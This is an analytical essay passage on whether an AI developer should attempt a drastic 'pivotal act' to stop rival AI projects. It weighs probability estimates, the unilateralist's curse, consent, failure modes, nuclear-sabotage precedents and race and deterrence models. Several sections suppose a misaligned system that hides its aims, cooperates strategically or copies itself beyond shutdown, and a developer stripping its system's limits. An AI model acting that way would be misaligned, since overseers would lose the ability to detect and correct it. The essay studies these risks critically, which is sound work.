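Under every estimate here except Yampolskiy's, the act would have to be at least three times as likely to save the world as to destroy it. If the default risk is 10%, it would have to be more than nine times as likely. Under the sceptics' estimate, it would have to be more than 800 times as likely to succeed as to cause a catastrophe.

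These numbers are rough guides to D, because they do not all describe the same event. Scribner notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. He also charts a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland in which experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave only 1% by 2030, even with rapid progress. Much of that gap presumably comes from different definitions of catastrophe.

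The estimates also include futures in which nobody builds a superhuman system, or in which someone finds a good way to stop the dangerous ones. A developer that already has a superhuman system, with rivals close behind, is in one of the more dangerous futures, so D at that moment could reasonably be higher than the overall estimate. But the developer would have to argue for the higher number, not just adopt the estimate of the people who are most worried.

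Nobody can test a forecast of extinction in the usual way, by setting a deadline and waiting. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that partly solves this by having AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. People can check those forecasts, and the results may reveal something about the larger risk. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050.

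Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess", and he gave one himself. A wild guess can still be useful for deciding how much to spend on safety research, where an error wastes money or effort. It is a much worse basis for an irreversible act, particularly when changing an already high estimate by a few percentage points can multiply the risk that seems acceptable.

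### A gamble or a key?

Critics of pivotal acts often see them as gambles that only a pessimist would take. In the comments on Critch's posts about pivotal processes, one critic said that a very high estimate of doom makes people favour acts that widen the spread of possible outcomes. Slightly more optimistic people have much less reason to favour such acts, especially when nobody can describe that spread clearly.

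In a simple model, the quality of the future follows a bell curve, and humanity survives if it exceeds some minimum. An act that doubles the width of the curve without moving its center raises a 5% chance of survival to about 21% but lowers a 90% chance to about 74%. A pessimist and an optimist can therefore agree about what an act does and still disagree about whether it is acceptable.

A defender of pivotal acts replied that such an act is like "a very specific key" for a very specific lock, rather than a desperate attempt to roll the dice again. He argued that a good outcome requires particular things to happen, and that random disruption will not produce them.

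In the formula, this means that s, the chance that an act ends the danger, is high for the right act and almost zero for most other drastic acts. That is a coherent answer to the critic, and it gives a developer a reason to reject many gambles that a high D would otherwise permit.

Nobody has publicly identified a pivotal act that would work. Yudkowsky disowns his best-known example, and the other candidates leave large parts of the problem unsolved. A developer that believes such an act exists, but doesn't know whether its own plan is one, is still gambling. The formula does little to rule out the gamble, because a high default risk (D) makes even a tiny chance of success look worthwhile. If D is 95%, an act with a 1% chance of success could carry almost a 19% chance of catastrophe and still pass.

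The two sides also disagreed about how often drastic acts are the solution. The critic gave acts planned as pivotal acts a 2–5% chance of being the solution. The defender thought most of humanity's hope lay in someone performing one. He expected AGI to be a distinct invention that would suddenly be very powerful, leaving little time for gradual measures. The critic suspected that both expectations came from a more basic intuition about sudden changes. If so, the estimates of D and s come partly from the same intuition, and agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems.

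### Why the most optimistic developer decides

The discussion so far has assumed a single developer weighing the odds. If several developers could each act alone, the one who thinks most highly of the act decides whether it happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

Suppose a pivotal act would do more harm than good, and five developers could each perform it. Each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The chance that all five refrain is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. If they decided by majority vote instead, at least three would have to make the mistake, and the chance of going ahead would fall below 1%.

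If N agents each have a probability p of mistakenly acting, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Bostrom and colleagues derive p by supposing that each agent's estimate of the act's value equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, each agent wrongly estimates a positive value about 16% of the time. With five agents, at least one acts in about 58% of cases.

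The curse arises because the highest estimate decides, even though nobody in this model is selfish or biased on average. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. The developer most likely to attempt a pivotal act is the one with the highest estimate of D and the lowest estimate of r. Since the acceptable ratio rises so steeply as D nears certainty, a modest overestimate of D can be enough to make a developer act.

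One of the paper's historical examples involves this kind of error. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium fission could produce a chain reaction and an enormous explosion, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, having concluded that he had overestimated the German threat (the default risk) and underestimated the chance that the United States would use the bomb offensively (the risk of acting).

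Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which agents in this position reduce their chance of acting alone by enough to cancel the curse. They could share their evidence, follow a law or a vote even if they privately disagree with it, or demand a larger margin before acting. In one version of the model, four agents who cannot communicate should each act only if the estimated benefit exceeds one standard deviation, rather than whenever it is positive.

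A common qualification is based on that last remedy. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that whether the curse afflicts a group of agents depends on how they reason. If everyone else able to act has decided against it, a rational developer would treat that as evidence and become more cautious. This is correct in theory, but the developer would need to know roughly how many others could act and what evidence they had, which is hard to find out when competitors keep their best systems secret.

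The curse can still matter when only one or a few developers have the capability, which is when the plan calls for acting. Defenders of pivotal acts might say it hardly applies then, since the formula gives just p for one agent, but the first developer to reach that point is not a random draw. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some agents lack a capability because they judged the initiative a bad idea and stopped working towards it. The people who thought superhuman AI too dangerous to build would therefore not be among the developers deciding whether to use it.

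The curse also supports part of the case for acting. A rival that builds a lethal system because it wrongly believes the system is safe is a unilateralist too, and D rises with the number of such rivals. A pivotal act is supposed to stop rivals from each deciding independently to take this risk, but the developer has to take the same kind of risk to carry it out.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a different objection, using history to defend acting alone. It relies on a concession by Bostrom and colleagues that conformity would not clearly have made the past better, since much progress came from mavericks whom their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. This record is a good reason to tolerate whistleblowers and unpopular scientists,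 but it is much weaker support for a pivotal act, because it can only include mistakes that humanity survived.

### Who may impose the risk?

Even a developer with perfectly accurate estimates would be choosing a risk for billions of other people, almost none of whom would have agreed to the pivotal act. The formula treats the choice as if the developer were risking only their own life, like a patient who accepts dangerous surgery because the disease is worse.

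Bostrom and colleagues consider a case in which three agents could undertake an initiative and two of them favour it, but almost all of the millions of others it would affect think it would do harm. They suggest that it might then be morally better to count the votes of everyone affected. They leave the question open, and note that the group of agents able to act is at least easy to identify.

People outside the companies are aware that AI might be dangerous. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll on this. But people can see a risk without agreeing to a drastic remedy. Someone who puts D at 5% would think that the act with a 50% chance of catastrophe and a 5% chance of success raised their risk of dying to more than 52%. They would have good reason to object, even if the developer believed it was saving them.

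The defender's best reply is that nobody consented to the default risk either. If rivals are about to expose everyone to a 95% chance of death, refusing to act does not protect people's right to decide, because they may soon be dead. This reply is persuasive if the developer's estimate is right, but the people affected would have to trust an estimate from a company that had already chosen to build the dangerous system.

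Requiring everyone's agreement would be too demanding, because a single objector could block even a very good plan. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic agent deciding instead of the most optimistic. A majority vote, or a decision by governments accountable to the people at risk, would avoid both problems. However, the developer would have to disclose its plan and how likely it thought the plan was to kill everyone. If the plan depended on surprise, disclosing it would lower its chance of success.

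## What happens if a pivotal act fails or only partly works?

The formula for weighing a pivotal act covered three results: it ends the danger, causes a catastrophe, or changes nothing. A real failure would almost certainly change something. The system might turn on its makers, or faithfully follow bad instructions. The act might stop only some rivals, or stop all of them for only a few years. Someone might notice the attempt and fight back. These outcomes differ mainly in how much the developer and everyone else can still do afterwards.

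### The system is misaligned

If the system is misaligned and strong enough to stop every rival, the act is itself the catastrophe, and nobody gets another move.

The developer might not realise this at first. A misaligned system would have its own reasons to stop other AI projects, since a rival superintelligence could compete with it for resources. It might therefore carry out the act exactly as asked. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its system is misaligned, and that it would shut down the rivals equally well either way, then seeing them shut down should leave that estimate at 50%.

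By then the act would also have disabled the other advanced AI systems, which might have been the best tools for detecting or resisting the developer's system. Cutting the power could still stop that system, but only if it had not yet copied itself elsewhere.

A misaligned system might instead try to take over and fail, because it was weaker than its developer thought. The developer could then shut it down, keep the records and warn everyone else. An incident like this could do more to bring about a worldwide halt than years of argument. But the developer would have to admit that it had been trying to disable other people's computers, which is a strong reason to keep quiet. Its rivals might also decide to be more careful rather than stop.

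### The instructions are wrong

Suppose a developer tells an obedient system to disable every chip that could help train dangerous AI. Some of those chips also run medical software, weather forecasts and banks' fraud checks, so disabling them could kill many people even if the system has no hostile aim. A narrower instruction would spare hospitals but might miss a rival's data centre disguised as a hospital.

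The developer can limit the damage if it built the system to accept an order to stop and notices the problem in time. However, anyone who seized the controls could give the same order, so a developer that expected a government or a rival to intervene would be tempted to leave out this feature. The rest of the world could treat the injured, replace the chips and arrest the people responsible. But rivals could replace their chips too, and the world would then have suffered the damage and gained little protection.

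Faults in a goal can stay hidden for years even when the goal is public. *Shutting down all competing AI projects* (Cederborg, 2024) gives an example from "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's proposal that a superintelligence should do roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In one prominent version, a kind of parliament represents everybody's wishes. Cederborg points out that this version gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most influence to those who want to do the most harm. He thinks a system that implemented this version perfectly would produce something much worse than extinction.

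A pivotal act has a far narrower goal, so there are fewer places where such a fault could go unnoticed. But somebody still has to define "dangerous AI project", and a developer planning in secret would have few people to check the definition.

### Some rivals escape

A pivotal act that stops most rivals can still leave the world no safer. Suppose the rivals together pose a hazard of 10% a year, and the act removes 80% of it for three years. This avoids a total hazard of 0.10 × 0.8 × 3 = 0.24. Suppose the rivals then rebuild in secret, share nothing about safety and hurry because they fear another attack. If this raises the hazard from 10% to 15% a year for five years, it adds 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, slightly more than the act avoided.

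The conversion to probabilities used in the toy model of accumulating rivals gives a 55.1% chance of catastrophe over the eight years without the act and 55.5% with it, excluding the danger of the act itself. If carrying out the act also has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance with the act rises to 57.7%.

The result depends heavily on the backlash, as the table shows.

| Change to the example | Hazard avoided | Hazard added later | Net change |
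| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.24 | 0.25 | +0.01 |
| No backlash | 0.24 | 0 | −0.24 |
| The reduction lasts five years | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| The act removes only half the hazard | 0.15 | 0.25 | +0.10 |
| The backlash raises the hazard by a quarter | 0.24 | 0.125 | −0.115 |
| The backlash lasts ten years | 0.24 | 0.50 | +0.26 |

If the act removes a fraction *f* of the yearly hazard for *m* years and then raises it by a fraction *g* for *n* years, it helps only when *fm* is greater than *gn*. The yearly hazard cancels out, so someone who puts it at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% should agree on whether the act helps, leaving aside the risk of carrying it out. A higher default risk makes the benefit or harm of a partial success larger but doesn't change which of the two it is.

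Stopping four out of five rivals would probably remove less than 80% of the hazard. The easiest projects to find are those that publish their research and let inspectors in, so the one that escapes is likely to be secretive. If that project carries 40% of the total hazard, the act removes only the other 60%, or 0.18. But a survivor with fewer competitors might feel less need to race, as long as it did not expect to be the next target.

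The developer could try again, though it would no longer have the advantage of surprise. It could also offer the survivors a deal, but they would have little reason to trust it. Governments might negotiate more successfully, especially if they had no part in the attack.

### Everyone stops, but only for a while

In the same example, stopping every rival for three years avoids 0.30 of hazard. The backlash adds 0.25, so the eight-year risk falls only from 55% to 53%.

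The delay helps much more if someone uses it to find a way to end the danger for good. Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone does so by the end of the third year. The eight-year risk is then 49% without the act and 42% with it, because the act makes the world more likely to survive until the solution arrives, and the solution also prevents the backlash.

However, the act could make a solution harder to find. Safety researchers need chips too, and countries that have just lost their data centres may refuse to cooperate. If the chance of a solution falls from 20% to below about 7%, the act does more harm than good.

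This is why Arbital does not count every delay as pivotal. One reader objected that a person who expected AI to kill everyone in six months to two years would value ten more years. The objection is reasonable if those years go into alignment or an inspection system. The developer would also have to start that work at once, because its rivals would be redesigning their factories to survive the next attack.

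### Pressure from inside the group

Even a permanent stop might give the winners less time than they expect, because some members of the group that controls the system may want to act before other members can stop them. Cederborg calls this "internal time pressure."

To isolate this problem, he assumes that almost everything else has gone well. A group of people with enhanced intelligence builds a limited AI that uploads their minds to computers. The AI also permanently removes the threat from competing projects, keeps the group calm and sane, and ensures that any later AI they launch will pursue the goal they choose for it. That later AI would act on its own authority, and the group can launch it by majority vote. A majority can also take away some members' votes, in case an enhancement goes wrong. The group already has a popular design, nobody has found a serious fault in it, and they plan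 to study it for as long as necessary.

As a precaution, only a quarter of the group receives each new version of the enhancement. After the upload, the newest generation realises that the latest version has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its votes.

The newest generation can wait and risk losing all influence over the design, or it can push for a launch and accept that the design may have a hidden fault. Its members are the most capable people in the group and probably the most persuasive. They could even argue honestly that waiting is dangerous, because another round of enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values.

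Cederborg argues that even such capable people could miss a serious fault, because making an AI pursue a chosen goal takes a different skill from judging the goal, just as landing someone on the Moon takes a different skill from predicting how the project would affect society. The best judge in a small enhanced group might also be worse than the best among billions of ordinary people.

The same pressure could arise without any enhanced minds. In Cederborg's other example, ordinary people control the limited AI, and a launch needs two thirds of the votes in a referendum. If 70% of voters favour one design but that share falls by one percentage point a year, its supporters will lose the power to launch it in a little over three years. They therefore have a deadline even though no rival is left.

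Cederborg admits that each added detail makes his main scenario less likely. He uses the scenario to answer people who think research into which goals are safe can wait until outside competition is gone. One plausible counterexample is enough to make that assumption doubtful, but we can't infer from it how often groups would behave this way.

The group could also reduce the pressure by having the limited AI enforce a waiting period of, say, fifty years, so that nobody could gain by rushing the launch. The factions would still compete over who would get a vote at the end, and today's majority would have to accept a rule that might cost it control.

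Some readers disputed whether an act that fails to buy ample time should count as pivotal. Others cited Arbital's fifty uploaded researchers as a counterexample. The disagreement is partly about words, but one reader drew the practical conclusion that people may be unable to tell in advance whether an act will be pivotal.

### What attacks on nuclear programmes have delayed

Nobody has attempted a pivotal act with AI. The closest real cases are attacks on nuclear programmes, in which states used force or sabotage to stop other states from acquiring a dangerous technology.

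In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak research reactor. Using Iraqi evidence, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route to a bomb, but also triggered a covert weapons programme where none had existed. The programme was grossly inefficient, but Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted the work.

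It is hard to say how many years the attack delayed Iraq, because nobody knows what Iraq would have done otherwise. In the Belfer Center policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, Braut-Hegghammer explains that Iraq wanted the reactor for know-how it could use later if it obtained an unmonitored reactor better suited to making plutonium. On her account, Israel delayed one possible route to a bomb but gave Iraq a reason to pursue another with more determination. A defender of the attack could reply that Iraq might have started a weapons programme anyway, with better equipment.

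Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is closer to the kind of sabotage an AI might carry out. It made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Estimates of how long it delayed Iran's enrichment program range from almost no time to about two years. Iran replaced the centrifuges and installed thousands more in the following years. The worm also spread outside Natanz, which is how researchers found it, and Iran could then defend against the same attack.

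The attacks of June 2025 were much larger. Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three Iranian enrichment plants known to be operating. According to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), US agencies had estimated before the strikes that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months if it decided to. Afterward they estimated nine months to a year, an increase of about six months between the midpoints. In May 2026, two months into a new war, the estimate was unchanged, partly because the United States had mostly attacked conventional military targets.

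Iran responded to the strikes by shutting inspectors out. Within days it passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Iran agreed to new inspection procedures in September 2025 but cancelled the agreement in November. The agency can no longer say how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is. Before the strikes, the stockpile included about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further.

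The inspectors still had not returned to the bombed sites by November 2026 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). They do not know exactly where another enrichment plant at Isfahan is, or whether it contains nuclear material (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). They had planned to visit it on June 13, 2025, but the bombing started that day.

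The strikes on Iran made a bomb slower to build and the nuclear programme much harder to monitor. Even the attackers have struggled to describe what is left. In written testimony, the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said that Iran's enrichment programme was "obliterated" and that Iran had made no effort to rebuild it (quoted in Hall and Schneid, 2026). At the hearing, she told senators that Iran had been trying to recover from the damage and still intended to rebuild (Al-Monitor, 2026).

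Iran's leaders may now want a nuclear bomb more than they did before the attack, but the evidence does not show that Iran rushed to build one afterward. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran's leadership increasingly interested in development of nuclear weapons* relays a report that US agencies think the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, is more interested in a nuclear weapon than his father was. Sharifi, in *Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb*, links the public debate about building a bomb partly to the weakening of a taboo after the father's death. The effect of the 2025 strikes is therefore hard to separate from the effects of the 2026 war and the change of leader.

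### How far the comparison goes

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A state with a small programme may find it too expensive to rebuild. A state partway to mastering the technology may or may not rebuild. A state that already has the expertise can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent.

An attack may have stopped a small nuclear programme in Syria. Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007, and nobody has found evidence that Syria rebuilt it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that UN inspectors confirmed the undeclared programme only after visiting in August 2026, nineteen years after the bombing and once the government had fallen.

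If AI developers follow the same pattern, a limited attack would be most effective against the least important rivals. A small company might give up after losing its chips, but a leading laboratory in China or the United States would still have its researchers, its algorithms and probably copies of its models. Its government would also have a strong reason to help it rebuild.

Knowledge does not always survive an attack intact, though. David Albright, a former UN nuclear inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He was referring to Israel's killing of Iranian nuclear scientists, which he thinks has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. The equivalent for AI would be killing or imprisoning researchers. This is one reason a developer whose pivotal act only partly worked could be tempted into worse acts.

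Nuclear history supports only a modest conclusion about AI. When Braut-Hegghammer wrote her brief, she counted only three targeted attacks on nuclear infrastructure: Osirak, the Syrian site, and the Allied attacks on a heavy water plant in Norway during the Second World War. The attackers also had ordinary human abilities. A superhuman system might find every hidden site, keep watching and act again whenever someone rebuilt. This would remove the main weakness of air strikes, but the developer would have to rely on the system for years instead of for one task.

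Some features of AI make partial attacks less promising than they are against uranium enrichment. Uranium is heavy and slow to enrich, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make another in minutes. Chips are a better target because few factories can make the best ones, but an attack on them would leave existing models in place.

### The attempt meets with force

Others might detect a pivotal act before it was finished. A government whose data centres were all failing at once could not easily tell whether an AI company was trying to prevent dangerous research or an enemy was preparing to invade. It might attack the developer's computers or the country that hosted them.

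Targets do not always fight back. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Syria in 2007 retaliated against Israel, but in 2026 Iran fought back against stronger attackers. After the United States and Israel attacked again in February, Iran choked off traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, blocking about 20% of the world's oil supplies, according to Arab News. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that by July, US analysts thought the United States and Iran were stuck between peace and war and that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position. In August, *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted* (Ben Ari, 2026) described the war as draining American military stocks while the nuclear programme remained unresolved.

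Iran was responding to a whole war, including attacks on its leadership, so its response doesn't clearly show how a state would react to losing only some computers. But Iran did not have nuclear weapons, and the most important rivals of an American AI company are in China, which has them.

Even a small chance of nuclear war could make an otherwise attractive act unacceptable. Suppose the default risk is 10% and the act has a 50% chance of ending the danger. By the earlier formula, its chance of causing a catastrophe must stay below about 5.6%. If a nuclear-armed state has a 10% chance of detecting the attempt, and a 20% chance of then starting a catastrophic war, the 2% risk from war takes up more than a third of that limit, before counting any risk that the system is misaligned.

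If the attack were detected, the developer could stop, reveal what it had done and help governments confirm that the attack was over. That would offer the best chance of avoiding a war, but the remaining rivals would keep their systems and the developer would probably lose its own. It would therefore be tempted to finish quickly, perhaps by removing any limits it had placed on the system. Governments could use military hotlines and a ceasefire to gain time if they could persuade each other that the developer had acted without their approval.

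## Does planning a pivotal act make the danger worse?

Planning a pivotal act could do harm even if the developer never attempts one, because other people react to what they think the developer intends. Andrew Critch argues this in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, published in June 2022 in response to *AGI Ruin*.

Critch imagines a laboratory that intends to burn all the world's GPUs. Other laboratories would fear that it was about to do something drastic and destroy the world by mistake. They would become more desperate to carry out their own versions of a pivotal act first.

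The laboratory would also need staff willing to violate other companies' property rights and cross national borders. Critch thinks a chief executive would find such people unnerving to employ. Someone who overrides other people's boundaries for the greater good might do the same to their employer, for instance by leaving with the AGI on a thumb drive.

Suppose fifty employees could copy the system, and each has a 0.2% chance per year of acting alone. The chance that at least one acts within a year is about 10%. If the laboratory recruits bolder people and each person's chance rises to 1%, the chance that at least one acts rises to almost 40%.

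The worry about staff applies mainly to private companies. Soldiers and police officers also use force against people who have not consented, but under laws and a chain of command. A government project could recruit people who would act only on lawful orders.

The worry that planning a pivotal act will make rivals hurry is more general. It matters most if the argument for a pivotal act is sound, because the developer then needs every month of its lead for safety work. But the plan does less harm if rivals are already going as fast as they can, since one more reason to be afraid would change little. Critch thought in 2022 that no successful laboratory was planning to carry out a pivotal act alone, so the reaction he described was a prediction.

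### How hostility turns into risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of such a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

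Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain from the cut is ε*se*/μ. The cut also adds a risk of ε if the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. The gain equals the loss when *s* = μ/(*en*), and every team chooses this level of safety (or complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1).

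The table uses the model's formulas with μ = 2, so the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams counts for twice as much as dropping every precaution.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
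| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A laboratory that plans to disable its rivals' computers gives them a good reason to fear its victory. The model does not include pivotal acts, but this fear raises *e*, the enmity between teams. With five teams that each know only their own capability, increasing *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 44% to 67%.

Enmity also reduces the level of safety that a given lead allows. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the second team and *e* is the level of enmity. A lead of 0.4 allows 80% safety if *e* is 0.5, but only 40% if *e* is 1. The leader therefore has to give up safety because its rivals fear it, even if it would like to be careful.

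Adding teams also usually makes the race more dangerous, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams cut corners in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win a race with more teams.

The teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. Depending on the situation, it can be more dangerous for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own, but when μ and enmity are both low, knowing everyone's can be safer.

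The model assumes that a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. Yudkowsky thinks even a careful developer using present methods would very probably fail. If he is right, enmity does less harm than the table suggests, because the precautions teams give up probably would not have saved them. Rushing would still bring the lethal attempt sooner and leave less time to find better methods.

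### How governments might respond

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that many of Yudkowsky's pivotal acts involve a laboratory gaining overwhelming hard power and then using it for something fairly limited, such as restricting powerful computers. The same power would let the laboratory dictate a new world order, so existing states would see the plan as a threat to their existence. Christiano thinks they would be correct, and he calls this kind of plan "toxic".

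Even if the developer sincerely wants only to stop dangerous AI, other governments would have to consider what it could do if it changed its mind or if someone else took control of it. The stronger the case that only a superhuman system could stop every rival, the more reason those governments have to fear that system. Christiano's criticism therefore holds even if the argument for acting is sound.

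In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to act on this fear. They propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states respond to any rival's bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The attacks would start small and covert, and could escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks suggests fully automated AI research as an example of a red line that would trigger sabotage.

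In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) observe that American assurances of peaceful intent would not comfort Russia. They also think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs huge data centres that are hard to put underground, most laboratories have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

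A developer planning a pivotal act would know this and try to protect itself. Suppose it is 12 months ahead, spends three of them on security, and loses another four to sabotage. That leaves five months for safety work, or more if its rivals are also delayed. Better protection could also push rivals towards more violent methods. As *Against racing to AGI* points out, if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

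Many critics doubt that MAIM would work. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that a red line at automated research comes too late, and that companies approach it so gradually that no single step clearly justifies an attack. Sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can restore an earlier saved version of their model. A delay may not deter a state that expects either to dominate the world or to be dominated, so its rivals would have to threaten much broader attacks.

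Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They add that threats can deter without precise red lines. For example, no rival has taken down the US power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what would provoke a military response.

Another critique, AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), warns that states could misjudge a rival's progress. A state might attack a rival that is stockpiling chips only for an ordinary cloud service. It might also miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. Such oversights are plausible, since DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025. Each side could also decide to attack first because it expects to be attacked if it seems close to superintelligence.

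A laboratory that openly plans a pivotal act creates more danger than the act's chance of success alone would indicate. A government that hears the laboratory announce its plan may also suspect other laboratories that have no such plan, and it has no reliable way to check.

People also disagree about who the aggressor would be. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja quote that phrase and answer that the bid for dominance is the coercive act, possibly an act of war, and that sabotage is self-defence. But a developer planning to burn its rivals' chips could call its own plan self-defence in almost the same words. If both sides think this way, each has a justification for striking first.

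It is unclear how likely governments are to go this far. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The activity would look much less harmless if the developer had announced that it planned to use its system for a pivotal act.

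War games give mixed evidence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) reports that in one game about an AI race, the states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. In the exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. These are small samples of people playing roles, so they show little more than that both reactions are conceivable.

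If sabotage slowed everyone equally, it might give safety researchers more time and so achieve the pivotal-act plan's aim, but the developer could not count on this.

The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, has published proposals to make both racing and sabotage less attractive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, trace the danger to the expectation that the first state to build AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want to make the United States more resilient, so that conflict is less tempting. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. A developer that announces a pivotal act works against these efforts, because it tells everyone that the winner really will take control.

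### When states reason the same way

Katzke and Futerman describe a government facing a choice much like the pivotal-act developer's. In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will develop superintelligence, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. If the United States considers those two outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, since 10% is less than 20%.

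Extinction and Chinese dominance are very different outcomes for humanity as a whole. If 5 points of the 20% are loss of control leading to extinction and the other 15 are Chinese dominance, the United States would raise the risk of extinction from 5% to 10% by going ahead. Because the word "catastrophe" has come to cover both outcomes, a plan to save the world can become a plan to beat a rival while the calculation stays the same.

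Katzke and Futerman mainly argue that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. The case for a race assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and want to survive. But if both assumptions are true, rivals have good reason to steal a racing state's work to keep pace, or to attack its project if they can't.

A project could escape attack in three situations, none of which helps the case for racing:

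- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. They are then not racing for a decisive advantage either.
- It keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, since rivals can watch its construction sites, energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals believe they can win. The race is then so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies to a pivotal act, except that Yudkowsky worries about careless companies and open-source groups as well as governments. These groups could build something lethal without understanding the danger or wanting to dominate anyone, so ignorance of superintelligence would not make them safe. The argument is therefore stronger against a race between states than against an attempt to stop a reckless laboratory. It still gives the developer a serious problem, because governments would be watching,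 whichever rivals it meant to stop.

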